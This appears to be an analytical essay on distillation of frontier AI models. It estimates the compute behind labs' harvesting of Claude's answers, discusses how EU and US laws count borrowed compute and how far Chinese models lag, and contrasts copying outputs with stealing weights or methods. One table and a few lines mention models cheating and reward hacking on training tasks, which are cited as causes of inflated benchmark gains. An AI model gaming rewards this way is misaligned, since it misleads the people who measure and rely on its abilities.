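The compute behind a set of collected answers is easier to estimate than the research. When a model runs, it multiplies each active weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2 FLOP per active weight for every token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the model also has to work backwards through its calculation to find out how to adjust each weight. That is where the 6 in the Commission's formula comes from. So for a teacher with *P* active weights that handles *D* tokens,

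$$C_{\text{answers}} \approx 2 \cdot P \cdot D$$

Applying this to the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 takes several assumptions:

- Anthropic counted the exchanges correctly, and all of them served to make training data.
- Each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. This is Lambert's assumption in Interconnects, as Anthropic published no token counts.
- Claude wrote all of those tokens, and the labs paid the Sonnet list price of $15 per million.
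- Claude has between 100 billion and 1 trillion active weights. Anthropic does not publish the number, and the range is meant to be wide enough to contain it.

| | MiniMax | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 13 million | 150,000 |
| Tokens | 130–325 billion | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Price | $2.0–4.9 million | $22,500–56,000 |
| FLOP, teacher with 100 billion active weights | 2.6–6.5 × 10²² | 3.0–7.5 × 10²⁰ |
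| FLOP, teacher with 1 trillion active weights | 2.6–6.5 × 10²³ | 3.0–7.5 × 10²¹ |
| Highest FLOP as a share of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ | 16% | 0.2% |

If MiniMax collected about 300 billion tokens, the smaller teacher would have used 6 × 10²² FLOP to generate them and the larger one 6 × 10²³, which is 1.5% or 15% of the compute behind R1. The compute for DeepSeek's exchanges would be negligible. MiniMax would also have needed only modest compute to learn from the text, since a student with V3's 37 billion active weights would need about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP to train on 300 billion tokens once.

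The assumption about tokens is the least certain. A coding tool resends much of the session with each request, so Claude may read more tokens in an exchange than it writes. Anthropic's list price for reading was $3 per million tokens, a fifth of the price for writing, and it charged even less for text that a customer sent repeatedly. At $3 per million for all tokens, MiniMax's bill would have been $0.4 million to $1 million. Resellers and shared subscriptions could have reduced it further. The American agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", taken literally, works out to about a thousand tokens per exchange. That would make MiniMax's total around 13 billion tokens, compared with Epoch AI's guess of 100 billion.

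Other errors make the compute estimate too low. Claude may write a long hidden reasoning trace before a short answer, and that work runs on the owner's chips. Producing the text in a training set can also take several times the compute that its length implies. Writing the 4 billion tokens that R1's students trained on would take R1 about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But DeepSeek used 5,000 chip hours to create its fine-tuning data, and if those chips ran at 5% to 20% of their top speed, as Denain and Wu assume for work of this kind, they performed between 1.4 and 5.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Much of the difference presumably went to text that DeepSeek generated and discarded. Anthropic counted requests, so its totals include any answers that the labs later discarded.

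Compared with DeepSeek's pretraining run, MiniMax's use of Claude looks much larger in dollars than in compute. DeepSeek's $5.3 million of rented chip time for pretraining bought about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the top of the range, MiniMax would have paid $4.9 million for between 6.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so a dollar spent on Claude's answers bought 5 to 50 times less compute than a dollar spent on chips. Part of the reason is that chips serving customers run less efficiently than chips in a pretraining run. The rest is that Anthropic's price has to cover its staff, any profit, and the cost of developing Claude, so a customer who pays the list price is already helping to fund Claude's training. Lambert's description of an API as a way to get more compute is still right for a lab that has money but can't get chips. A lab that could rent chips and wanted only compute would get far less for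 its money from an API.

Even $4.9 million is a small sum beside the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

### Charging the student for the teacher's training

The largest item left out is the compute used to train the teacher model. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1 but calls this a speculative guess. At that figure, training the teacher would have taken 70 to 700 times as much compute as using it to generate 300 billion tokens.

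If R1 did learn from o1, which DeepSeek denies, counting all of o1's training toward R1 would raise R1's total from 4 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times the original figure. But OpenAI's customers and its own smaller models also benefit from that training. If five labs learned from o1 and each counted all of its training, their combined totals would include 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for o1, five times what OpenAI used to train it.

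Double counting can happen even within one company. R1 starts from V3's pretrained weights, so its compute total has to include V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also used the finished V3 to rewrite reasoning examples for R1's fine-tuning, which makes V3 one of R1's teachers. Adding all of that teacher's compute to R1's total would count the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining twice.

Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward the student also doesn't reflect how much the student learned. Alpaca's total would include all of GPT-3.5's training compute, although imitators of that kind mostly copied the teacher's style. Applied consistently, the rule would also add the compute for OpenAI's models to V3's total, because V3's training data included answers from those models that people had posted on the web. The same would apply to nearly every recent model.

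Labs currently leave the compute used to train and run a teacher model out of the student's total, which makes the student's methods look better than they are. For example, some people doubted that DeepSeek could have trained a model as strong as V3 with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because Meta's Llama 3 70B took around twice as much and scored far lower. Epoch AI's analysis of V3 attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, pointing to architectural improvements that Llama lacked. Those improvements are real, and DeepSeek published them. But comparing two finished models can't separate the effect of better architecture from that of better training text, some of which a stronger model may have written. Anyone who credits the whole difference to DeepSeek's algorithms will overestimate what another lab could do by adopting them. Attributing the whole difference to copying would also be wrong, since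 Llama's web text probably contained ChatGPT's answers as well.

A third method would spread the compute used to develop the teacher over every token it generates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.50 on research and training for each dollar it spent serving customers. If compute divides in the same way as money, 300 billion tokens from a teacher with a trillion active weights would account for 6 × 10²³ FLOP of generation and 9 × 10²³ FLOP of development. This method avoids double counting and is roughly how a company has to set its prices. But it measures what the owner spent rather than what the student gained. A lab that chose 4 billion excellent tokens would be assigned one seventy-fifth as much compute as a lab that collected 300 billion mediocre ones, and might well learn more.

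### Compute-equivalent gain

The trouble with all three methods is that they start from what the teacher cost, not from what the student gained. The compute-equivalent gain avoids this. If a lab reaches a result with the teacher's answers by spending $C_{\text{with}}$ of its own compute, and $C_{\text{without}}$ is the least it would have needed with the same methods but without the answers, the gain is

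$$G = \frac{C_{\text{without}}}{C_{\text{with}}}$$

If a lab reports 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the gain is 3, the fair figure for comparing its methods with another lab's is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A gain of 1 means the teacher's answers made no difference, and a gain below 1 is possible because some teachers' outputs make a student worse. The gains of two labs that learn from the same teacher can be added without double counting, because each gain describes compute that a lab avoided using, not compute that anyone used.

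Nobody can observe $C_{\text{without}}$ directly, since the lab didn't train that model. Researchers have to estimate it by training versions without the teacher at several levels of compute and seeing how fast the score improves. If the score on some test rises by *b* points with each doubling of compute, and the teacher's answers add Δ points, then

$$G = 2^{\Delta / b}$$

The compute gain from training on a rival's answers depends on the test used to measure it. Suppose the answers add 10 points to a model's score. If doubling compute adds 5 points on that test, getting the same improvement from compute alone would take 4 times as much. If doubling adds only 2 points, it would take 32 times as much. Epoch AI found very different gains on mathematics and science questions for models trained on R1's outputs. A lab that wants to look efficient, or an accuser who wants the copying to look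 decisive, can therefore get the number they need by picking the test.

The gain also depends on what counts as the lab's own compute. If a lab spends 12.3% of its research compute on final runs, as Z.ai does, and a teacher's answers saved it two-thirds of the compute for those runs but no experiments, the gain is 3 on final runs but only about 1.25 on all research compute. For every 100 units of research compute the lab used, it would have needed 124.6 without the teacher, with 36.9 for final runs and the same 87.7 for everything else. If the teacher's answers mainly saved experiments, the gain would be larger on all research compute than on final runs, and a figure calculated from final runs would miss most of the benefit.

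It is also hard to say what "without the teacher" means. In 2023, a lab that couldn't use OpenAI's models had to pay people to write answers. Today it could download an open-weight model and generate as many answers as it liked. The gain from a closed rival's answers is then only the improvement over the best free teacher, which may be much smaller than the gain over having no teacher. Training a student without any model-written text is also hard, even for an experiment, because the web contains so much of it.

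The compute-equivalent gain is still a reasonable measure, but any estimate of it should name the test, the alternative teacher and the kind of compute. A comparison of money rather than compute should also include the price of the answers in $C_{\text{with}}$. At $2 an hour, MiniMax's highest estimated bill would rent about 2.4 million H800 hours, nearly as many as V3's pretraining took, so the teacher's help looks much less free in dollars than in FLOP.

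### Which borrowed compute the law counts

Several laws use the amount of compute that went into a model to decide whether it needs extra precautions, largely because developers can estimate that amount themselves. Lawmakers therefore had to specify whether the total includes compute used for another model whose outputs become training data, or leave the question open.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Act's preamble lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward that total. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains a model on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible should include the compute used to generate that data, including any samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples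 and keeps the best 10 counts the compute used for all 100.

The Commission also lets developers leave out the compute used to train "parent" models for distillation, to train reward models, and to do research that contributed only knowledge. They need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because they may not be able to tell it from other public data. The guidelines aren't binding in court, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

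Under the rules, the compute total for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student would include Alibaba's pretraining of Qwen2.5, because a developer that builds on existing weights has to count the compute that trained them. It would also include the compute R1 used to generate the 800,000 samples, as long as the samples are not public, but not the compute used to train R1. A developer that trains on another company's text would therefore count at most the compute used to generate that text, not the compute used to train the model that wrote it.

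The text of the rule on synthetic data does not limit it to data that the developer generated itself, so a lab that bought private answers from Claude would probably have to count the compute Anthropic used to write them. The lab would struggle to estimate that compute to within 30%, as the Commission expects, because it doesn't know how many weights Claude uses. The uncertainty hardly matters for a model near the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since even 300 billion tokens from a teacher with a trillion active weights would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP to generate, or 6% of the threshold. How the Commission treats the compute used to train the teacher matters far more. If it had counted that compute in full, every model distilled from a teacher above the threshold would be above the threshold too.

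This makes the exemption for public data odd. A lab that trains on a published collection of Claude's answers doesn't count the compute used to generate them, and a lab that collected the answers itself could presumably exclude that compute by publishing them. The guidelines also treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly adjusts the model's weights, which excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

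At least one law firm's summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), says that the original model's compute also counts for models made by distillation or quantisation. That makes sense for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, because the new model contains the old one's weights. For distillation, the claim contradicts the Commission's list of exclusions.

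California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That list doesn't include generating training data, whether with the developer's own model or a rival's. The more natural reading is therefore that the compute a rival's model uses to generate examples doesn't count, though a lawyer might argue that generating them is part of fine-tuning.

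New York's legislature originally took a different approach. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The bill text from the New York State Senate defined distillation to include any supervised learning technique that used a larger model or its output, so training on text from a rival's API would have qualified.

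This rule set a much lower threshold for students of very large teachers, which avoided the problem of working out how much of the teacher's compute belonged to the student. V3's published $5.576 million would have been just over the threshold if DeepSeek had distilled V3 from a teacher large enough to qualify. R1's $294,000, taken alone, would have been far below it. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training such models. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in a year, so the clause would probably have applied more often to large companies' own smaller models than to outsiders' copies.

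The legislature seems to have dropped the clause in 2026, when, according to the New York State Senate's amending bill, it repealed and replaced the article that contained the clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a new threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counted over the original training run and later work, and a revenue test that replaces the $100 million test for large developers. If the new definitions follow California's as closely as that suggests, the two American laws would treat the borrowed compute the same way.

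| Compute spent on | EU, systemic-risk threshold | California's SB 53 | New York, as passed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's final training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Doesn't count | Not listed | Not listed |
| Writing the answers | Counts, unless the data are public | Not listed | Not counted, but a lower threshold for distilled models |
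| Training the teacher | Doesn't count | Not listed | Not counted, but decides whether the lower threshold applies |

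## How much of a rival lab's performance copying explains

Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude to have a "negligible" effect on its next model, while the American agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. Such judgements differ partly because people are estimating different things. Some estimate how much of a lab's catching-up came from copying, and others how much the lab would slow down if it could no longer get the rival model's answers.

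### How far behind Chinese models are

A common yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, and a model with capability *C* should score

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-d)}}$$

on it. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the index fits all the results together, it can compare models that took different tests, and a high score on an easy benchmark raises *C* very little.

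On this index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, trailed by less than the average. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gave it a preliminary score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and estimated the gap from those models' release dates. Other estimates use different measures, and thezvi reports the last two in the table.

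| Who estimated | What they compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, on ECI | 7 on average |
| scaling01 | K3 and the nearest American models, on ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Trend lines for the two countries, on ECI | 6.1 |
| scaling01 | K3 and the nearest American models, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| thezvi | K3 overall, by judgement | about 6, at least 4 |
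| Ryan Greenblatt | K3's pretraining only | about 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models before K3, on narrow hacking tasks | 4–7 |

Small changes in these figures mean little, because a single model release can change the gap by several points. On 17 November 2025 the best American model in Epoch AI's data was about 5 points ahead of the best Chinese one. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, and the lead grew to almost 9 points. By October 2026, SCSP put K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Fable 5 at 163. scaling01's July figures were lower for both models, but the gap was also about 5 points.

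### Epoch AI's several-fold guess

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed that training on a stronger model's outputs makes compute several times more efficient, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. If each doubling of compute raises scores by about the same amount, a tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings. A threefold gain covers 1.6 of them, a little under half, and a fivefold gain covers 2.3, or 70%. Under these assumptions, copying could account for much of the lab's progress in catching up and still leave it well behind.

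Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. It first considers the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on text generated by R1. A lab using ordinary pretraining would need several times more compute to match their scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times more to match them on MATH. Epoch AI distrusts a gain that varies so much between tests, and looks for cases that cover a wider range of benchmarks.

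Olmo 3, from Lambert's team, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation along with many other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. That bound holds only if the models it beat had not used distillation themselves. They may well have trained on other models' outputs too, in which case the comparison leaves out the part of distillation's gain that all of them shared.

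The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI describes as distilled from larger ones. Judging by how fast they run, they probably have several times fewer weights. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though Epoch AI admits that this makes the small model look better than it is. On Epoch AI's own index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5 mini scores 144.2, slightly less than OpenAI's o4-mini had scored sixteen weeks earlier. OpenAI could train GPT-5 mini on everything its teacher produced, including the full probabilities and hidden reasoning that a rival can't buy, but GPT-5 mini still ended up further from its teacher than K3 was from Fable 5.

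Epoch AI also gives reasons why a rival might gain less than Epoch guessed. Besides the losses in small student models and the lab's need to do its own reinforcement learning, distilled models may do well mainly on the benchmarks their makers targeted, and leading companies can keep their best models private.

### Who puts the share lower, and who higher

In his February Interconnects essay, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens of rival models' answers between them, enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully. But he did not consider this a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities, and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect in months gained. In July 2026 he remarked that public research shows little effect while data from governments and companies show more. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this difference, because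 the published experiments mostly use small student models and the government and company data are not open to them.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that cutting Chinese labs off from Western models would not slow them much. He points out that Western labs pay specialists in mathematics, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, through data suppliers such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. He describes this as distilling from people, while Chinese labs distil from Western labs and from each other. China has plenty of experts who could do the same work, he argues, but labs prefer to use a model as the teacher because it is much cheaper and less trouble. He says Zyphra does too.

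Millidge also argues that copied answers mainly give reinforcement learning a starting point, which is seldom the hard part. Labs struggle more to build varied training tasks that a model can't cheat on, and to check its answers reliably. This is a good argument against the idea that copied solutions are decisive, but a weaker one against the importance of copying in general. By Anthropic's account, the labs also had Claude write tasks and grade answers, so they may have been using it for exactly the work he calls difficult.

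Soon after K3's release, Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, tried to estimate how much different factors contributed to its "outsized benchmark gains", the part of its performance that seemed to need explaining. thezvi reprinted his numbers, which people often mistake for a breakdown of K3's overall ability.

| Cause of K3's unusual gains, in Leech's guess | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
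| Training aimed at common uses, and shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and reward hacking | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Real gains in general ability | 10% |
| Innovations that Western labs didn't already have | 10% |

Of the 15%, Leech attributed only 3 points to imitating Claude's outputs, 5 to Moonshot's own synthetic data graded by a leading model, and 7 to sampling many answers and letting a leading model pick the good ones. If that is anywhere near right, Anthropic would hinder a copier more by detecting requests for grades than by hiding Claude's reasoning. Leech offered the numbers as a guess and did not show how he reached them, so they are mostly useful for ranking the causes.

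Several people with reason to know K3 well thought copying couldn't explain all of its performance. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, credited a small, very talented team with strong research. The chief executive of Arena, whose coding leaderboard K3 topped, made a similar point to The Information. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, also didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance away, and his view carries more weight because it goes against his employer's interest.

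The American government's position is much stronger. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation lets the six companies they accuse develop models in significantly less time and for less money. That is compatible with everything above, since even Millidge calls copied data cheap and efficient. The word "core" goes further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) takes a similar view in a joint report of 20 November, which finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The report has a classified annex, so the committee may have evidence that outsiders can't see.

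Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on the idea that good answers matter most. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's July 2025 reasoning model, Qwen3-235B, took almost the same training compute, 4.9 and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's model scored 145.3 and OpenAI's 139.6. OpenAI had an unlimited supply of answers from its own best models, so Alibaba probably had some other advantage. But OpenAI may not have tried to make GPT-OSS as strong as possible, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap slightly.

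### Whether 37 days is long enough

If Moonshot distilled Fable 5 for K3, as alleged, it had to do so in the 37 days between their launches. How Moonshot could have used Fable's answers depends on which stages of K3's training were still to come.

*Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on Moonshot's technical report, lists the training stages in order. Moonshot pretrained the model on progressively longer texts, then did supervised fine-tuning. Next it used reinforcement learning to train nine specialists, each for one combination of subject area and effort level, and finally it trained a single model to match all nine by on-policy distillation. K3's training data reportedly stop in early 2026, months before Fable came out, so Fable can hardly have contributed to pretraining.

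A rival's answers would most naturally be used in supervised fine-tuning, which comes right after pretraining. If Moonshot used answers collected before Fable went offline on 12 June, it would have had under five weeks to train nine specialists and merge them. In *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer reports that the reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks ran in 51 million sandboxes, small isolated virtual machines in which the model tries things out. Running them all in 34 days would mean 1.5 million a day, which seems fast for a lab short of chips.

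Moonshot could have used Fable later in training, though. A lab can add a round of fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, according to Interconnects. But Interconnects' outline of Moonshot's earlier K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5 shows fine-tuning only at the start. Moonshot could also have retrained one specialist, perhaps for coding, and merged it with the rest. Using Fable as a judge during reinforcement learning would have been harder, because Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks in the middle.

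So Fable may have improved parts of K3, but it can't be the main source of K3's ability. Older Claude models could have contributed more. Greenblatt put K3's pretraining about eight months behind, while thezvi judged its later training to be closer to the frontier and credited distillation with part of the difference. This pattern fits copying from older Claude models, but it also fits a lab with few chips and good reinforcement learning, because a chip shortage hurts pretraining most.

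The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer because OpenAI launched Sol only seven days before K3. K3 beat Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and it can't have done so by copying Sol. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, though, and K3 may have learned from older GPT models.

### Whether the copies are narrower

CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that a developer copying a rival's model can target particular skills through the prompts it chooses and how many it sends. A model that gained much of its ability from copying should therefore look stronger on the skills its developer targeted than on others.

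K3 appears to lag least on agentic and programming work, the kind that Anthropic says Moonshot was after. It trails by less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short programming problems, and by about five months on ECI, which covers more ground. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Opus 4.8 on many of the coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported, but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's long hacking exercises.

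scaling01 proposes a sharper version of the test. American companies make their models refuse dangerous requests in hacking, biology and chemistry, so a lab that learns mostly from those models should be unusually weak there. The results for K3 conflict. One security researcher found that it did worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his firm's tests, while another tester put it level with GPT-5.5. In computational biology it beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark on which Fable refused most of the questions. If K3 had got its biology by copying, it somehow learned more than those models knew.

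A lab could also build a narrow model without copying anyone. Reinforcement learning improves the skills for which a lab has tasks, and every lab makes tasks for the benchmarks that customers read about. Leech attributed 45% of K3's unusual gains to training aimed at benchmarks and common uses, three times the share he attributed to distillation. Chinese developers may also not train their models for hacking. Narrowness is therefore weak evidence of copying, though a consistent lead over the supposed teachers across a broad range of skills would have been strong evidence against it.

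### Whether closing access widens the gap

If Chinese labs depend on the outputs of American models, they should fall behind when they lose access to those outputs. Anthropic came close to testing this in 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected organisations. The analyst scaling01 converted Anthropic's own capability figures and estimates that the model scores about 161 on ECI. K3 came out 100 days later and scored more than five points lower.

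That gap may not be due to lost access, because a Chinese model would normally have needed seven months to match Mythos anyway. The forecasts are a better test. From its July trend lines, scaling01 expected Moonshot to reach 161 around 23 December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and Z.ai about a week later. The combined trend for all Chinese models pointed to March 2027, or 11 months. All of these lags are longer than the historical average, which could mean that restriction works. It could also mean that Mythos was a bigger leap than usual, and scaling01 cites a rumour that it has 10 trillion weights, against K3's 2.8 trillion.

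Anthropic also ended the experiment early by releasing Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable scored within about a point of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's models were on sale throughout. A Chinese lab that matches Mythos this winter could have done so by training on Fable's outputs, and a lab that doesn't match it may only lack chips.

Although OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from September 2024, Chinese labs came closest to the American frontier on SCSP's chart four months later, when R1 was released about 3 points behind. Either DeepSeek got hold of the hidden reasoning, as the House committee alleged, or it didn't need it. By November 2025 the gap had grown to about 9 points, although the agencies say that Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax were all copying American models that autumn. The release of Gemini 3 Pro explains part of that increase. SCSP warns that such curves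 can't separate a lab's own progress from what it copied.

### Why followers trail, and how a student gets ahead

A lab that only copies its rivals starts each round late. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, fifteen weeks before the public could use Fable 5. A copier then has to collect answers, filter them, train and test, while the leader is already working on its next model. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would need a new training run of perhaps three months. A model trained on another model's outputs also usually ends up less capable than the original.

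A student model can still surpass its teacher. Lambert's example is a Claude Sonnet model that was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus, along with quick iteration and well-chosen data. A student can also learn from several teachers, taking coding from one and mathematics from another. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, whether or not the teacher could have solved them. Lambert thinks it unlikely that Chinese models will pass the American frontier this way, but says that people who call it impossible are forgetting Sonnet. K3 already beat Fable 5 on 12 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks.

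How much the lag depends on Chinese labs following American ones matters most if American companies slow down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would become in that case. They separate homegrown capabilities, which come from China's own chips, people and data, from those that derive from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and companies could act on it. In *America First*, mtslive takes the hopeful view that if Chinese labs depend on public American models, the United States could slow progress everywhere without a treaty. The essay cites Leech's estimate in support, but that estimate attributes 15% of K3's unusual gains to distillation, which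 is a poor reason to expect Chinese labs to stop when American ones do.

If the agencies are right, Chinese labs would get close to the last public American model and then stall, whereas if Millidge is right, they would hire their own experts, pay more for training data and carry on past it.

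## How copying outputs differs from stealing weights or methods

A lab that trains on Claude's answers ends up with a different model, with its own weights and training methods. Much of the public argument confuses this with copying Claude itself or the research that produced it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, points out that a distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems and cannot see the model's internal workings.

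| | Training on outputs | Taking the weights | Taking the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | Answers to use as training text | The finished model | Training recipes, code, know-how |
| Usual route | Accounts, resellers, published datasets | Break-in, insider or leak | Insider, leak or break-in |
| What the taker must still pay for | The answers and its own training | Chips to run the model | Its own training, with fewer experiments |
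| Closeness to the original | Similar on the skills covered, usually weaker elsewhere | Identical | Depends on the taker's own compute and data |
| Time needed | Weeks to months | Hours to days | Months |
| Traces | The provider's logs, the teacher's habits in the student | Access logs, identical behaviour | Copied files, little in the model itself |

### Outputs, weights and methods

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two standards for a copied model. An accurate copy performs as well as the original on some task, while a faithful copy gives the same output as the original for every input. Training on outputs aims only at accuracy. A model trained this way keeps its own vocabulary and internal design, has some knowledge the original lacks, and makes its own mistakes. Collecting the outputs can take only days, but the training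 that follows takes weeks even if the lab already has a pretrained model. Most of the evidence of copying is in the provider's logs, but large business customers can produce some of the same patterns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Stolen weights are an exact copy of the model and don't take up much space. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 fills about 670 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit connection can transfer in about an hour and a half. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory to hold it. The thief spends nothing on training and can take a model its owner has never released, but doesn't learn how to build the next one.

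Weights have leaked before. In January 2024 someone posted a model called Miqu online, and users noticed that its answers closely matched those of models from Mistral, a French company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models.

Methods include the mixture of training data, the settings for a long training run, the code that keeps thousands of chips working together, and knowledge of what has failed. Much of this spreads legally when engineers change jobs or labs publish papers, but copying confidential files is a crime. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft over files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing software.

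A lab that steals methods still has to pay for its whole training run, but it saves on experiments, which Denain and Wu estimate cost several times as much as the final runs. Its model needn't resemble the victim's.

### A model that should have needed five times the compute

Suppose a lab's chips could have supplied at most 10²⁴ FLOP for training a new model, and the model performs like others that took 5 × 10²⁴. An analyst who trusts both numbers has a fivefold mismatch to explain, and might suspect that the lab stole something. If the lab trained the model itself, the mismatch is the product of two factors:

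$$\frac{C_{\text{normal}}}{C_{\text{own}}} = G \times E$$

Here *G* is the compute-equivalent gain from a teacher's answers, and *E* is how many times less compute the lab's methods need than the usual ones. If *G* is 3, which fits Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain, *E* only has to be about 1.7. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so six months of ordinary progress would raise *E* to about 1.7. A teacher's answers and a comparison with slightly older methods can therefore explain the whole mismatch without any break-in.

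The Next Web wrote that the US government was asking how much of DeepSeek's efficiency "was earned and how much was extracted", which amounts to asking how large *E* and *G* were.

Other signs would also differ between the three acts. If the lab trained on a rival's outputs, its model should be strongest on the skills the lab collected answers for, and it may have the teacher's verbal habits or watermark. The rival should find heavy traffic in its logs from the months before the release. The gain should also be limited, and a fiftyfold mismatch across a broad range of tests would be far more than Epoch AI thinks a teacher's answers can provide.

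If the lab stole the weights, its model should match the original almost exactly, including on obscure facts, odd mistakes and the way it divides text into tokens. The lab would have needed almost no training, so it could have used its chips for something else. A fivefold mismatch would be odd, because the same theft could have given the lab a model a hundred times beyond what it could train. A careful thief might spend the 10²⁴ FLOP on further training to disguise the copy. That would change the model's style and many of its answers, but the network's dimensions are much harder to change without building a new one.

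If the lab took methods, its models of every size should perform well for the compute used to train them. The advantage would carry over to its next model, and its outputs would show no sign of a teacher model's style. But a lab that invented the same methods, or hired somebody who knew them, would look the same from outside. Only documents could show the difference, such as code that reproduces the victim's peculiar variable names and bugs.

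Distillation makes the mismatch weaker evidence of theft because it makes mismatches common among labs that stole nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of labs that stole weights or methods show a fivefold mismatch, compared with 2% of labs that stole nothing and did not train on a rival's answers. If no lab trained on a rival's answers, seeing the mismatch would multiply the odds of theft by 40, so an analyst who had put the chance at 1% should raise it to 29%. Now suppose half of the labs that stole nothing train on a rival's answers, and 40% of those show the mismatch. The mismatch then appears in 21% of the labs that stole nothing, so it multiplies the odds of theft by less than 4, and the analyst's 1% rises to just under 4%.

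The lab's pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, is the best evidence for telling these cases apart. Answers bought from a rival's model mostly enter training later, and even 300 billion tokens of them would be only 2% of V3's pretraining data. If the pretrained model already predicts ordinary text as well as models that took five times the compute, training on a rival's outputs explains little of the mismatch, and the analyst should suspect better methods or chips that the lab hasn't declared. If the pretrained model is ordinary for its compute and only the released one is exceptional, training on a rival's outputs becomes much more likely, though good reinforcement learning could have the same effect.

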